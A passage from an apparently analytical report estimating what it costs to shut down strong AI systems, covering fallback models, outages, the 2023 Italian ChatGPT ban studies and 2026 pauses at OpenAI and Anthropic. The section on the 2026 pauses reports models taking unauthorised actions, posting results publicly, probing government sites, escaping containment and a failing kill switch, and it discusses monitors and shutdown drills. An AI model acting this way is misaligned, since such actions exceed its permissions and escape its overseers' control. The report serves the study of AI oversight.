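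*d* × (1 − *c* × *v* / *s*).

The table shows how this changes the loss of 2.9% when *s* is 2, *v* is 1.6 and the developer shuts the system down one day in seven.

| Limit on the fallback | Share of the work taken over (*c*) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.9% |
| Switching takes four hours of each day-long stop | 0.83 | 4.8% |
| The weaker model can't do 30% of the work | 0.7 | 6.3% |
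| There is capacity for half the work | 0.5 | 8.6% |
| The fallback is down as well | 0 | 14.3% |

People can reduce these losses by doing the remaining work unaided. In this example, that would keep every loss at or below 7.1%. It would make little difference if the system were ten times as fast as people.

The weaker model can't do some tasks at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. Anthropic wants that outcome for dangerous requests, but it leaves a security researcher with a legitimate request without an adequate fallback. On other work, a team can avoid much of the loss by reordering its tasks. If it saves the difficult 30% for days when the strong system is available and gives the weaker model a full day of easier work during the shutdown,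 the loss falls from 6.3% back to 2.9%.

A team that knows where its fallback comes closest to the strong system can save those tasks for the shutdown. The right tasks may not be obvious. Cheng and Dong (2026) note in *LatentRouter* that the model with the best average performance isn't the best on every input. Among models that handle images, for instance, one may be more reliable on dense text and another on charts. Anthropic claims that Fable 5's lead grows with the length of the task, so short tasks would have been a sensible choice for Opus 4.8.

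Capacity is less of a problem for a developer that switches to one of its own models, because the shutdown frees the chips that ran the strong system. Customers who switch to another company need that company to have spare chips. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, or longer if capacity allowed, which suggests that it had little spare capacity. But OpenAI and the companies that host GLM-5.1 handled sudden several-fold increases in traffic from OpenRouter, though these may have been small compared with their total traffic.

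Fallback models can also need more tokens for the same job. *Quantitative Analysis* reports about 42,000 tokens for GLM-5.2, 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5, apparently for comparable tasks. A customer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would use 2.6 times as many tokens, which raises the cost and puts more demand on the second provider's chips.

### Software built for one model

When Fable 5 became unavailable, users got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, but their requests were not passed on to that model. A person using a chatbot could pick another model from a menu. Software that requested Fable 5 by name would have failed until someone changed the name or the software's own fallback took over.

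In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that might still be using the withdrawn models, including through aliases and automatic routing. It also warned that companies may need to review a replacement before using it, because they may have promised customers to use a particular model or may have to validate a new one under their industry's rules. Such reviews could take longer than a day-long shutdown, in which case the fallback would save nothing.

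A developer can do most of this work in advance by approving the fallback, connecting it to the same tools, and testing it on real tasks while the strong system is running. If switching still takes four hours, the fallback doesn't help in a four-hour stop, but it can cover five-sixths of a day-long one. Shutdown drills would show how long the switch takes in practice.

### Faults that the fallback shares

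A fallback may have the same fault that made the developer stop the strong system. Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic used this to argue that the withdrawal was unnecessary. But if the government had responded by applying the same standard to every model, customers would have lost their fallbacks too.

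Hidden faults are more worrying than known ones. If staff shut down a model because they suspect that its training has taught it to deceive them, an older model from the same developer may have the same tendency, since it may have learned from similar data and rewards. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. But we can't tell from similar overall scores whether the two would go wrong in the same circumstances.

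A model from another company is less likely to share such a fault, although both companies may use some of the same training data and methods. It is harder to set up, because staff have to send confidential research to the other company or obtain a model they can run themselves. A developer could keep its own older model for routine stops and another company's model for the rare cases when it suspects its whole family of models.

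Better outside models became available soon after the withdrawal. Willison (2026), writing on 12 July, judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If he was right, customers losing Fable 5 in July could have switched with much less loss than in June. A developer whose system is well ahead of all its competitors has no comparable outside model to switch to.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

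Having several providers is little help if they all fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all developed faults within about half an hour of each other. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* reports that ChatGPT's trouble began at 10:58 a.m. Eastern time. Users of Google's Gemini reported problems too, but Google never confirmed a general outage. All three confirmed outages were over by 3:38 p.m.

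Anthropic's fault affected Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, so a customer who had planned to fall back from one Opus model to another might have found both unavailable. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, reported at 11:49 that most Claude models had recovered, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had not. The coding tool Cursor also failed, despite having access to models from several companies, and blamed the trouble at Claude and Grok.

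The timing is hard to explain as chance. At the failure rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late summer, ChatGPT and Claude would be down at the same time for only about 25 minutes a year if their faults were independent. If Grok had an uptime of about 99%, all three would be down together for about 15 seconds a year. The overlap on 3 September was much longer.

Nobody has identified a common cause for the outages. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it said it had fixed within about an hour, and Musk's SpaceX traced Grok's failure to a computing centre in Memphis. Two partial explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. All the services are probably busy on a weekday morning in the United States, when extra demand can turn a small fault into an outage. People who couldn't use ChatGPT may also have gone to its competitors and overloaded them.

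Ordinary outages of the fallback add little to the cost of a planned shutdown. Over a random 24-hour stop, a fallback with Claude's August uptime of 99.36% would be down for about nine minutes on average. The risk is greater if many users switch to the fallback at once, or if whatever stopped the strong system also stops its competitors, as a government order could. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable. If an order covered every powerful model, developers would have to fall back on older models or on people, who might no longer work as fast as they did before AI.

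## What was measured when people lost access to AI

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train it. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access four weeks later, on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns. ChatGPT was then four months old and was a chatbot, not an agent, so a programmer could ask it to write some code or explain an error but had to copy the answer into a project, test it and fix it. The ban is still the best-studied case of people suddenly losing an AI system, because it came without warning and cut off one country while its neighbours kept access.

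### How to measure the effect of a ban

Three papers estimate what the ban did to programmers, using the public record of activity on GitHub. A simple comparison of Italian developers before and during the ban would be misleading, because activity also changes for other reasons, and Easter fell nine days after the ban began. The papers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries.

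Suppose activity fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% in the other countries. Under this method, the 4% counts as the effect of whatever influenced all the countries, such as the approaching holiday, and the other 6 percentage points count as the effect of the ban.

Comparing Italian developers with those elsewhere works only if both groups' activity would have changed in the same way without the ban. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether activity followed the same trend across the countries in the weeks before the ban. They can also repeat the analysis with a false start date and see whether an effect appears where there should be none.

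### Three estimates of the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first estimate of the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban within three weeks of its start, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered.

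The 50% refers only to releases of finished software. Among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Releases are so rare that the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The same developers' broader activity, including the code changes they submitted, did not change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change in releases or broader activity. The paper is therefore weak evidence that programmers got half as much done.

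Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with a study of over 36,000 users, adding Spain to the comparison countries. They recorded whether each user produced anything on each of the four working days, Monday to Thursday, on either side of the ban. They found no significant overall change, and their margin of error makes a fall of more than about 4% unlikely. The exception was that the chance of a user closing an issue (a bug report or feature request) on a given day fell by about a third.

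Less experienced developers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two business days of the ChatGPT ban, though the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors that they were slow to notice. They cite Kabir and colleagues, who found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and that users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

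Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different result with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They counted new projects, commits and pull requests for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Italian developers produced 6.4% less during the ban, or 8.7% less when only its first week was counted. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

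| Study | Users | Compared with | Period of the ban covered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two business days, then three more | Releases down about 50% for two days among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later paper | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No overall change, but more output from less experienced users |
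| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks | Output down 6.4%, and 15.2% among the newest users |

*Beyond Code* reports its main result as a 6.4% gain from having ChatGPT. If output falls by 6.4% without ChatGPT, though, access had been raising output by 6.8%. The difference is trivial here, but it grows quickly as losses rise, as does the difference between lost output and delay.

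### Why the estimates disagree

The papers disagree partly because they count different things. If a developer who usually makes ten commits a day makes eight, the later Kreitmeir and Raschky paper still records a day with output, whereas *Beyond Code* records a 20% fall. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted the amount of activity, and their results stayed broadly similar.

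Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to reveal the effect, because software development runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That may be true, but their own estimate is larger for the first week than for the full four weeks, so a short window doesn't explain why the other paper found no effect.

The papers' differing results for beginners are the hardest to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky split users in half by account age, so their less experienced group includes people who had been on GitHub for six years. *Beyond Code* looked at the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Complete beginners may have lost output while slightly more experienced users gained, but neither paper tests this. Account age is also a crude measure of skill, since an expert can open a new account.

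The 6.4% estimate depends on which weeks before the ban are used as the baseline. Weekly figures from Bonabi and colleagues show Italian activity drifting down relative to the other countries before the ban began, although none of those earlier weeks differs significantly from the last one before the ban. A simple average of the weekly figures gives a fall of about 6.4% against the eight weeks before the ban, but only about 4% against the last four.

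The weekly figures do not show a steady adjustment either. Compared with the week before the ban, output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The first three figures suggest that people were learning to manage without ChatGPT or finding ways to access it, but the fourth fits neither explanation and may be due to chance.

Many Italians found ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose quickly. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the time spent finding workarounds caused the brief drop in releases. People who regained access would have made the ban's average effect look smaller. Most employers would not have this problem when measuring a real shutdown, because a stopped model is unavailable from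 every country.

Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, which completed code as they typed. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether it had replaced ChatGPT by comparing projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. The gap is within the margin of error, so they conclude that there was no meaningful switch to Copilot, but the figures are equally compatible with Copilot having reduced the loss somewhat.

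The papers also disagree about whether other chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that people could still use Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues answer that Bard was not released in the European Union until July 2023, and Claude was not released in Europe until May 2024. Those dates suggest that Italians had no officially available substitute, although anyone using a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT could have tried Bard the same way.

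All these figures are averages over Italian developers on GitHub, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of the developers relied on it, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among those who did. This may be one reason such studies find small effects. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI at work and reports productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials, 15 to 30% in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments, where an outside event changes who has access.

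### Whether people caught up afterwards

If people only postpone work during a stop, their output should rise above normal when the system returns. Italian developers lost 6.4% of their output during the four-week ban, so to make it up over the next four weeks they would have had to produce 6.4% more than usual. *Beyond Code* reports that their output in those weeks was 0.7% below its level before the ban, and the margin of error rules out a full recovery of the lost work.

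After access returned, Italian developers did 9.6% more code review, issue reporting and discussion than before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this to the time ChatGPT saved. But developers also had ChatGPT before the ban, so some of the increase may be reviewing they had put off.

The lack of a rebound suggests that postponing work may not eliminate the cost of a shutdown. This evidence is not conclusive, because many open-source developers work in their spare time and have no manager waiting for the missing code. A laboratory with a deadline would have more reason to catch up.

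### Losing one model but keeping the agent

A more recent interruption came in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. Usage and revenue figures did not measure how much work customers lost, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) gives a partial answer for programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can record which model helped with a change to the code. Hua used these records to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

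The developers switched models almost completely. In those three days, 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5. During the withdrawal, under 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8. Yet their work barely changed by Hua's main measure, the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 after it returned. In the two weeks after it returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5.

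Hua suggests that Opus 4.8, the older model, could already do most of the tasks developers give to agents. If so, it was a nearly perfect fallback for ordinary programming.

However, these measures could easily have missed a loss. The developers were already merging over 90% of their pull requests, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined, the person who wrote the change had also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge usually shows only that the author considered the change finished. A developer who spent twice as long correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes could have had the same merge rate. Hua also had no reliable comparison group for the number of pull requests, and left out the weekend just after the withdrawal, when any disruption from the switch would have been greatest, because changes submitted then might contain earlier work.

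Hua's study comes closer than the Italian papers to measuring an interruption of coding agents. But the developers in it never had to work without an agent, so the study can't show what would happen if every capable model stopped at once.

### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do without such a fallback. The researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. Eleven people took part, but the researchers excluded one who did not follow the rules. Of the other ten, six were students, and the rest were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use a model, and gave interviews afterwards.

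Without the models, some participants asked other people for help, although they worried about being a burden, and two found human help better than a model's. Others went back to ordinary web searches, which now seemed laborious. One accepted imperfect English in her emails to her professor instead of polishing them. Some adjusted their schedules or worked overtime because tasks took longer than they had expected.

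Others put work off until they had access again. One participant said at the end that she had been postponing things and should now start on them. Another would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People can only schedule the work that most depends on AI around a shutdown in this way if they have notice.

Participants also said that they understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and that the results felt more their own. A laboratory might value this better understanding, since it would help people check the system's output more carefully once access is restored. But the same participants said that relying on models had kept them from building skills, and the junior developer said he could not even find a bug.

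Oh and colleagues did not measure output and had no comparison group, so the study can't be used to estimate how much output was lost. They collected 200 diary entries, an average of five per person per day. That was the minimum they had asked for, so the count is weak evidence of how often people missed their models. The overtime suggests that measured output can hold up during a stop because people work longer, so a laboratory should record hours as well.

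### Developers who would not work without AI

By the winter of 2025–26, experiments in which programmers sometimes worked without AI had become difficult to run. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

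Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason people declined.

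In the remaining data, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR considers both unreliable and probably too low, because the missing people and tasks are likely those AI helps most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

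The experiment was spoiled because developers had a choice of tasks and kept those that depended most on AI away from the times when they might not have it. During a one-day shutdown they could do the same, and lose only the small amount that AI adds to their other tasks. METR's low estimates may therefore be closer to the loss from a short shutdown than to the full value of AI.

The refusals also show that having people work without AI as a fallback requires them to be willing as well as able. Employers can insist, but staff may then do almost no work that day.

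### The outage that cut productivity "by 90%"

On 24 February 2026, Claude had an outage that drew more than 4,700 problem reports at its peak. Yuchen Jin, a startup founder, wrote on X that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90% and that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* states the figure as a claim in its headline, but the article describes it as a joke. Nobody had measured productivity. One user quoted by NDTV dismissed the idea and told people to adapt.

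Jin's remark about his habits is more informative than his number. Another user had also written no code for months while building a project of more than 6,000 lines, and felt that he was forgetting how to code but getting better at planning. People who work like this have handed all their coding to AI, whereas Italian programmers in 2023 still wrote code themselves with AI's help. These few posts come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the change is.

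### What the figures imply for short stops

The measured losses are small for people who use AI as an assistant. A 6.4% fall over four weeks amounts to 0.5% of a year's output. The next table converts the estimates into the loss from a shutdown on one day in seven, assuming each day without AI has the same effect and nobody catches up on lost work later.

| Case | Output lost while AI is unavailable | Output lost with one day off in seven |
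|---|---|---|
| New recruits, METR | 4% | 0.6% |
| All Italian developers, Bonabi and colleagues | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Newest Italian developers, Bonabi and colleagues | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| Returning developers, METR | 18% | 2.6% |

These results support the view that an occasional day without a chatbot or an early coding agent is tolerable, but they can't be extrapolated to a stronger system. If all of someone's work were like the METR developer's 20-hour tasks, Jin's 90% would be accurate, and people working without AI would prevent little of the proportional loss.

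Losing ChatGPT at night usually didn't affect Italian programmers' work because they were asleep, but agents can work through the night. If people take over for an eight-hour day during a 24-hour shutdown, they cover only a third of the lost hours, so even if they worked as fast as the agents, two-thirds of the work would be left undone.

The people in these studies also knew their own projects. The Italian programmers, for example, had written most of their code themselves, so they could continue working on it without help. When agents have planned and carried out weeks of research, staff may spend much of the first day of a shutdown finding out what the agents were doing. None of these studies followed people through repeated stops, so they don't measure how much the disruption would shrink with experience.

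## Pauses at AI laboratories in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their AI research several times in 2026. Their researchers use the strongest models every day, so these pauses resemble the shutdowns Greenblatt proposes more closely than a national ban or a public outage does. However, most of the pauses followed an incident and lasted for weeks, and neither company set out to measure how much work it lost.

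### What stopped and what kept running

| Pause | What stopped | What kept running | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Not stated | Not published | New tests and a new monitor |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Stronger isolation of research systems and wider monitoring |
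| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Other models, and Astra work that met the rules | Varied by workload | Moving each workload to a more secure environment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and some hacking evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days | Security tests and repairs, and a ban on internet access during training |
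| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model | Other research and product releases | At least six weeks | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its safety progress |

OpenAI built the model in the first row to work alone for hours, days or weeks. While a limited group of staff was using it, it did things they had not authorised, such as posting results on a public website. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. When staff replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access several weeks before it disclosed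 the pause.

The new monitor can stop a single session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. A false alarm now interrupts one session, whereas the original pause made the model unavailable to everyone.

The pause in July and August followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, as did other research and work on customer products. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

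OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. From 7 August, it allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments, so many workloads had to wait until engineers moved them. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, so that work should have lost the least time.

Anthropic's summer pause came after its models took unauthorised actions in outside systems during testing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* specifies that it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations.

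### When the September pause began

In September, an OpenAI research model briefly gained limited access to the internet, and the company halted work with its most capable models. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives 20 September, citing OpenAI's incident report. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the pause to different incidents from the summer, which OpenAI disclosed a few hours before news of the pause broke on Friday 25 September.

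ANI quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days, so that date is probably a misprint.

According to TechSpot's headline, OpenAI's kill switch also failed. The company improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training. A shutdown drill earlier in the year might have exposed the fault before OpenAI needed the switch.

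### Adding up the days

OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day pause total 25 days, or 6.8% of a year. Uptime of 90% allows a developer 36.5 days of downtime a year, which would be enough for both pauses and leave more than 11 days for drills and ordinary faults.

But no single system was down for 6.8% of the year. In the summer, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on models it meant to release. In September, it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, whether or not it meant to release them. Some work continued even on the restricted models. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of Astra's computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed went to testing safety and security improvements.

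Other work stopped for much more than 25 days. If the hold on the largest planned training run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days, and if OpenAI stopped the same run again in September, the total was 50 days, or 13.7% of a year. That is nearly as much as stopping one day in seven. OpenAI's customer products kept running through the summer pause.

OpenAI has not published how much of its work each pause stopped, or how long the earlier pause in internal use lasted, so outsiders cannot calculate its company-wide downtime share. The length of Anthropic's delay does not give its company-wide share either. The six-week delay is 11.5% of a year, more than the 10% allowance, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

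### What happened to the chips

The restrictions on Astra produced the best available evidence of substitution inside a laboratory. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The computing power allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages also reveal roughly how large a part of the work was affected. Let *A* be the computing power that Astra-class models had before the restrictions and *B* the amount that other models had. The increase for other models equals 85% of the fall for Astra, so

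0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*.

This makes *B* about 2.9 times *A*, so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power. Total use fell by only 2.3%, because researchers found other uses for most of the chips taken from Astra. If all those chips had stood idle, total use would have fallen by 15.1%.

The company probably saved less useful research than this. If the replacement work was worth 70% as much per chip as the Astra work, the company avoided about 60% of the loss (0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595). Some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway, since teams were still restarting work that OpenAI had stopped in July. The figures also cover only one week, when researchers probably still had many postponed experiments to run.

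Substitution worked much less well when OpenAI shut down the container service. Many kinds of training relied on that service, so computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply and stayed low while teams changed their workflows. To keep its chips busy during a stop like that, a developer needs work that can run without the shared service.

### New tasks for staff and agents

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also gave security work to pretraining researchers and paused development of new product features. Nolan reports that the engineers' move started in April, months before the training pause, so the pause can't have caused it. The move therefore shows that a laboratory can redirect a large group of people,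 but not that it can do so quickly.

The delay that began in November is a clearer case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. Some of these people would otherwise have worked on the delayed model. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) says the delay made this possible, but Anthropic might have fixed many of them anyway.

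A pretraining researcher can learn a security team's systems and do useful work there in six weeks, but someone moved for one day would spend much of it finding out what to do. A laboratory that shut down one day a week would get more from its staff if it gave each of them a regular second task and kept a list of work ready for those days.

During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, which OpenAI disclosed so that others could protect themselves. OpenAI thus had some agents do useful work while much of their normal work was stopped. It isn't clear which models the agents ran on. If the pause covered those models, OpenAI must have made an exception for security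 tests.

### Whether either company published a cost

Neither company appears to have said how much research or revenue it lost to the pauses. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Anthropic warned in its October share prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure.

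*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if competitors kept going at full speed and the company finished its model six weeks later than planned. Better preparation could win back some of that time, for example by preventing a failed run.

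Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that the company was joining several major share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, so investors could already have known about it.

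Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check how far the company moved it. The same objection applies to most of what is known about these pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the dates, reasons and figures themselves.

### How much of the research AI does

No cost has been published, but the companies' measures of AI's part in their research can give a rough range. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If a laboratory with that share shut down its AI system for 25 days, it would lose 1.8% of a year's research if the work led by AI stopped and everything else continued normally, or 6.8% if all its research stopped.

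The 26% measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the share of output that would be lost without it. The loss could be smaller because people could take over some of that work, or larger because the work that people lead with Claude's help would also slow down. The figure also doesn't account for some projects being worth far more than others. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, which adds another source of error.

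OpenAI found that, over the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, and the figure doesn't measure how long people would have needed without the agent. But it suggests that much of the output depended on both people and agents, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to either.

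OpenAI also counted working time. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. By that measure, AI did 76% of the work, nearly three times the share of work that Anthropic says Claude leads. The two companies may differ, but the gap is mostly because running time and counts of who leads are both poor measures of results.

METR's estimate of how fast research is advancing is more useful here. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Their main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80%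 of the acceleration to AI, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

If the earlier pace is 1, Anthropic's pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.18, or 38% slower. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates, with AI's share of the acceleration kept at 80% for METR's figures and set at 100% for the staff estimates.

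| Estimate of the speed-up | Progress lost while AI is off | Loss from 25 days off in a year | Loss from one day off in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, METR with other laboratories' models | 23% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 1.9 times, METR's main estimate | 38% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 2.8 times, top of METR's interval | 51% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 4 times, Anthropic staff in March | 75% | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| 12 times, Anthropic staff in October | 92% | 6.3% | 13.1% |

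The staff figures are much less reliable than METR's. The estimate of four times comes from a survey of 130 employees (Quartz, 2026), and the estimate of 12 times comes from informal polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

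METR's figures have serious limits too. They measure progress on well-defined tasks, which may exaggerate progress on research that is harder to check. Anthropic's researchers used AI during the earlier period as well, so the 38% describes a return to older tools, and losing all AI would slow research more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

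METR's main estimate of the loss from a weekly day without recent AI is about 5%, well below Greenblatt's one-seventh. But the loss may be growing quickly. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Reactive pauses and regular shutdowns

OpenAI's pauses differed from the brief stops on suspicion that Greenblatt proposes. They began after its models had already done something they should not have, and ended only after engineers had strengthened the company's defences, which accounted for much of the delay. After a false alarm, a developer could restart in the same environment and lose little beyond the time spent stopped. The 2026 pauses are therefore a poor guide to what a day-long investigation would cost, and they probably cost more than investigations lasting the same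 number of days would.

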